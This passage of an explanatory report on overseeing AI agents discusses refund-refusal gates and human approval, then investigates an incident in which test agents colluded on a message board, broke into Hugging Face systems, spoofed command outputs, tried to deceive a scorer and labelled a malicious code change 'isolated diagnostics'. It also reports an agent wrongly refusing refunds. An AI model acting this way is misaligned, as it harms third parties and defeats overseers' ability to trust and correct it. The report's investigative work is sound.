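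The agent might also quote a real passage that does not apply. A policy sentence such as "Promotional fares are refundable for 30 days only" would seem to justify the refusal even if the agent quoted it for an ordinary ticket. The gate therefore has to check the fare type and the surrounding policy text.

On day 120 the agent could quote the 90-day passage again, and the gate would correctly allow the refusal. But the agent may still have decided from its remembered 30-day rule, and requiring a passage gives it a reason to post-rationalize. The customer on day 120 is no worse off, and customers between day 31 and day 90 have some protection as long as the gate works.

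If the gate records the refusals it blocks, the airline can use them to learn about the underlying fault. For example, the agent is probably applying a 30-day limit if most of the blocked refusals concern requests made between day 31 and day 90. The gate checks only refusals, so it can't detect requests that the agent ignores, and the airline would need another check for refunds that the agent should not have granted.

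### Human approval

For serious actions, a gate can refer the decision to a person. Aegis suspends the agent and shows a reviewer the tool's name, its full arguments and any warning signs. The reviewer then clicks "Allow" or "Block". A person can use knowledge the software lacks, such as a recent policy change that nobody has entered in the file yet.

The reviewer can only judge what is on the screen. For the refund refusal, the tool's arguments might be only a booking number and the word "refused", which would give even a careful employee no reason to object. If the agent adds its own summary, "45 days since purchase, policy allows 30", the employee may accept the error along with the request. Showing the policy passage next to the purchase date would be better.

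It is unclear how often people approve agents' requests without proper scrutiny, and trials of the gates do not resolve this. Yuan and colleagues measured attacks, false alarms and delay, but not human reviewers' decisions. The tests in *Parallax* used simulated human responses.

Reviewers may well be careless at times, because needless requests can overwhelm them just as a monitor's false alarms can. If a company's agents make 50,000 tool calls a day and a gate needlessly holds 1.2% of them, reviewers get 600 extra requests a day, and a small team would have to rush.

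A high approval rate would not prove that reviewers are careless, because most requests may deserve approval. If 980 of 1,000 requests are sound, someone who approves everything without reading it is right 98% of the time. To measure how carefully its employees review requests, the airline could mix in some that it knows are wrong, with the tools disconnected so that approving them has no effect, and count how many the employees approve.

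## What investigators could establish after real failures

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report on the attack, and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. All three could read the agents' reasoning and private messages as well as their actions, so the case shows how much investigators can establish even with very full records.

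The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must exploit a specified flaw in a program and return a secret code, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI meant them to work separately and offline. Some began leaving notes for one another in an internal service that supplied software packages. Between 11 and 13 July, agents got into parts of Hugging Face's production systems and copied private data and code.

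### Checking that the records were complete

Wijk and colleagues worked mainly from a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each the trace of one agent. The message board copy had 1.2 million entries, which made up more than 70,000 messages and files. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, and the investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, for most of the reading.

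At first the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. They drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one, to find out how much was missing. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those (OpenAI later traced six). A larger check by OpenAI suggested that the set contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

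OpenAI then searched for all ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July that contained the board's location, and found 1,196. With these added, the investigators could trace 99 messages in a new sample of 100 to an agent. They conclude that their agents wrote "well over 95%" of the messages. This is slightly too confident, because one miss in 100 is compatible with a true share of about 95%.

Even these transcripts had gaps. Some ended early, and others lost a stretch of activity when the agent's environment reset to an earlier state. Two of the 100 messages came from an agent whose record of writing them was lost in such a reset, and nobody would have known about that loss without the board. The agent later found the messages and noted in its reasoning that it did not remember sending them.

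The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. The investigators estimated these from tool outputs that happened to include the current time. When they hid known times and estimated them again, the median error was 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours. The test also drew more heavily on stretches with many known times, so it may understate the typical error. The order of the main events is therefore much more certain than the order of any two messages.

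### How the agents were counted

| Finding | Basis | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,200 agents used the board | Transcripts that contain the board's location | May include agents that only read it |
| About 700 took part in the attack | GPT-5.6 Sol's classification of the transcripts | Depends on what counts as taking part |
| Agents knew the attack was outside their task | Statements in their reasoning, from a search of 10 to 30 transcripts | Too few to say how many knew |
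| Most wanted to learn how the test was scored | GPT-5.6 Sol's labels for 100 agents | The investigators did not check the labels in detail |

The figure of 700 includes agents that clearly acted in support of the attack, such as by searching the internet for exposed Hugging Face passwords. A count of agents that ran commands on Hugging Face's machines would probably be much lower. Both counts are legitimate, but a reader who sees only "700 agents attacked" can't tell which one was used.

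The investigators used fixed text patterns to sort the messages by type, such as questions and results, and a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Terra, to sort them by project. The model could not reliably distinguish plans to falsify transcripts from plans to deceive the scorer directly, so the investigators merged those two groups.

### What the agents did and why

The agents downloaded four private code repositories and private datasets, including an archive from a related test. These observed actions fit more than one motive. OpenAI describes the agents as trying to find or steal solutions to their tasks, and Fortune (2026) gave the same explanation in July. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scorer worked.

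The investigators' best evidence is that, within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym, and they wrote to one another that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had not included such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flag. Instead, hundreds of them spent days looking for ways to make their results look legitimate, which led to the search for Hugging Face passwords.

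The investigators also had GPT-5.6 Sol label the reasons that agents gave in their reasoning. It labeled the 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have several labels.

| Stated reason | Agents |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
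| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack in the test | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

These labels do little to distinguish the two explanations, because at least 86 of the 100 agents must have had both of the first two labels. When the model had to choose one main reason, it chose the scorer for about 60% of the agents and solutions or past attempts for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that these reasons are hard to tell apart, because a record of a past attempt could contain a solution or a clue about scoring. Their explanation still seems better, mainly because agents that could already produce the flag had little use for an answer key.

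It remains an inference, though, because stated reasoning can leave out an influence that changed a decision, as experiments with planted hints have found. The investigators also could not rerun the agents without the mistaken belief about the scorer, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the internal research model behind about 95% of the attacking agents.

OpenAI has some evidence about causes that does not rely on the agents' own explanations. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, but these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that had been solved. This strongly suggests that being given tasks they could not solve led agents to use the board. The effect may have been indirect, since hard tasks take longer and agents that reasoned for longer were also more likely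 to take part.

Some statements in the reasoning are convincing because they count against the agent. One agent noted that the attack was outside its intended scope, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A lack of reasoning about something is harder to interpret. Searches of the transcripts found very little reasoning about deceiving people, but one agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under the label "isolated diagnostics", which would have misled a human reviewer whatever the agent's reason for choosing it.

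This episode also showed a problem with using GPT-5.6 Sol as the reader. Its summary did not make clear that the change was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked it to look again, it suggested that its first summary might have overstated the concern, because the other agents on the board had approved the change. Wijk and colleagues found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that had carried out the attack. Wijk and colleagues noticed no deliberate deception in its analysis, but could not rule it out.

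### False results in genuine transcripts

The two reports appear to disagree about whether the agents managed to tamper with their records. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of their set, in which an agent made a command return a false result or secretly ran a different command. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST".

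Both statements could be true if OpenAI means that no agent changed an entry after it was written. Wijk and colleagues also found no successful case of that up to 13 July. The logging system accurately recorded the tool's output, but the output was false. Hashes and signatures would not have exposed this. To detect it, an investigator needs a separate record of which commands ran, kept where the agent can't reach it.

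All the fakes the investigators found were small and obvious tests. They warn that they may have missed subtler ones, and an earlier search for deception had missed the practice completely.

### How OpenAI identified its own agents

The strongest finding in the case is that the attackers were OpenAI's agents, and it needed records from both companies.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an earlier message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
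| 27 June | An alert leads staff to ExploitGym agents using a message board; the staff on call advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken control of the package service, and shut it down |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 11–13 July | The agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion, without knowing who was behind it |
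| 19 July | An alert about other activity leads OpenAI back to ExploitGym |
| 20 July | The two companies compare their evidence |

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. Three days later, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files from an outside account that the agents had used for storage. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials after the attack, and had found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. A match on this many details is very unlikely to be a coincidence, and nobody had to interpret the agents' thinking to make the connection.

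It is much less clear why the earlier warnings did not stop the tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and says the leaders responsible for incidents did not recognize the message board's significance. But it does not explain why on-call staff let the run continue on 27 June.

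The outside investigators could not answer this question because OpenAI's handling of the incident was outside their agreed scope. OpenAI could also redact their report and limited them to 30 word-for-word excerpts of the agents' reasoning. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. They stand by their conclusions, but acknowledge that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of their decisions about the text.

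### The Medicare portal

Investigators can at least use dates to separate slow detection from slow reporting. OpenAI's agents accessed a portal of Medicare, the American health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, on 18 June 2026. OpenAI knew of this in August and reported it to the government on 10 September, 84 days after the access. If the company first learned of it in August, it took 44 to 74 days to detect the access and another 10 to 40 days to report it. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI told the affected company on the day it made the connection.

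The dates do not explain either delay. The first might be due to missing logs, or to an alert that somebody read and dismissed, as on 27 June. The second might be due to an internal investigation, legal advice or a reluctance to report. To determine the causes, an investigator would need the first log entry or alert that mentioned the portal, and the messages in which staff decided what to do about it. The agents' traces would help little, because the second delay resulted from human decisions.

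### Invented references and quotations

Failures in published text are often much easier to establish. In 2026, a report by the consulting firm KPMG and a book by Steven Rosenbaum were among the published works found to contain invented references or quotations. Before publication, an editor can check a reference by looking up the title and author and opening the source, and can check a quotation by searching for the exact words in the cited source or asking the person quoted. Neither check requires access to a model or its logs.

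Checking only a sample of a report's references is risky. If 10 of 200 are invented, an editor who opens 30 at random has about a 19% chance of missing all 10. Checking every reference is safer, and a program can first flag titles that appear in no catalogue. A person still has to check that the real sources support the claims.

These checks show that a reference or quotation is false, but not how the error arose. A language model may have invented the reference or quotation, or a person may have miscopied a note. The drafts and the author's chat history could show which happened, if the author kept them.

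### How often such failures happen

METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Calculating a rate from this number requires knowing how many runs the agents made and how many failures went unnoticed. The 44 known cases would imply about 88 in total if people notice and report half of all such incidents, and about 880 if they notice and report one in twenty.

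The known cases are also not typical. Hugging Face had security staff who noticed an intruder, and readers can look up a suspicious quotation. If an airline's AI agent wrongly refuses a customer a refund, the customer may believe the email, and then no one will investigate.

To estimate how often agents fail, a company would have to check a random sample of ordinary runs and plant some known failures to measure how many its reviewers miss. After the attack, OpenAI searched millions of past runs for misbehaviour. Its report shows that agents probed their surroundings more often as one training run went on, but it gives no rate for agents customers use.
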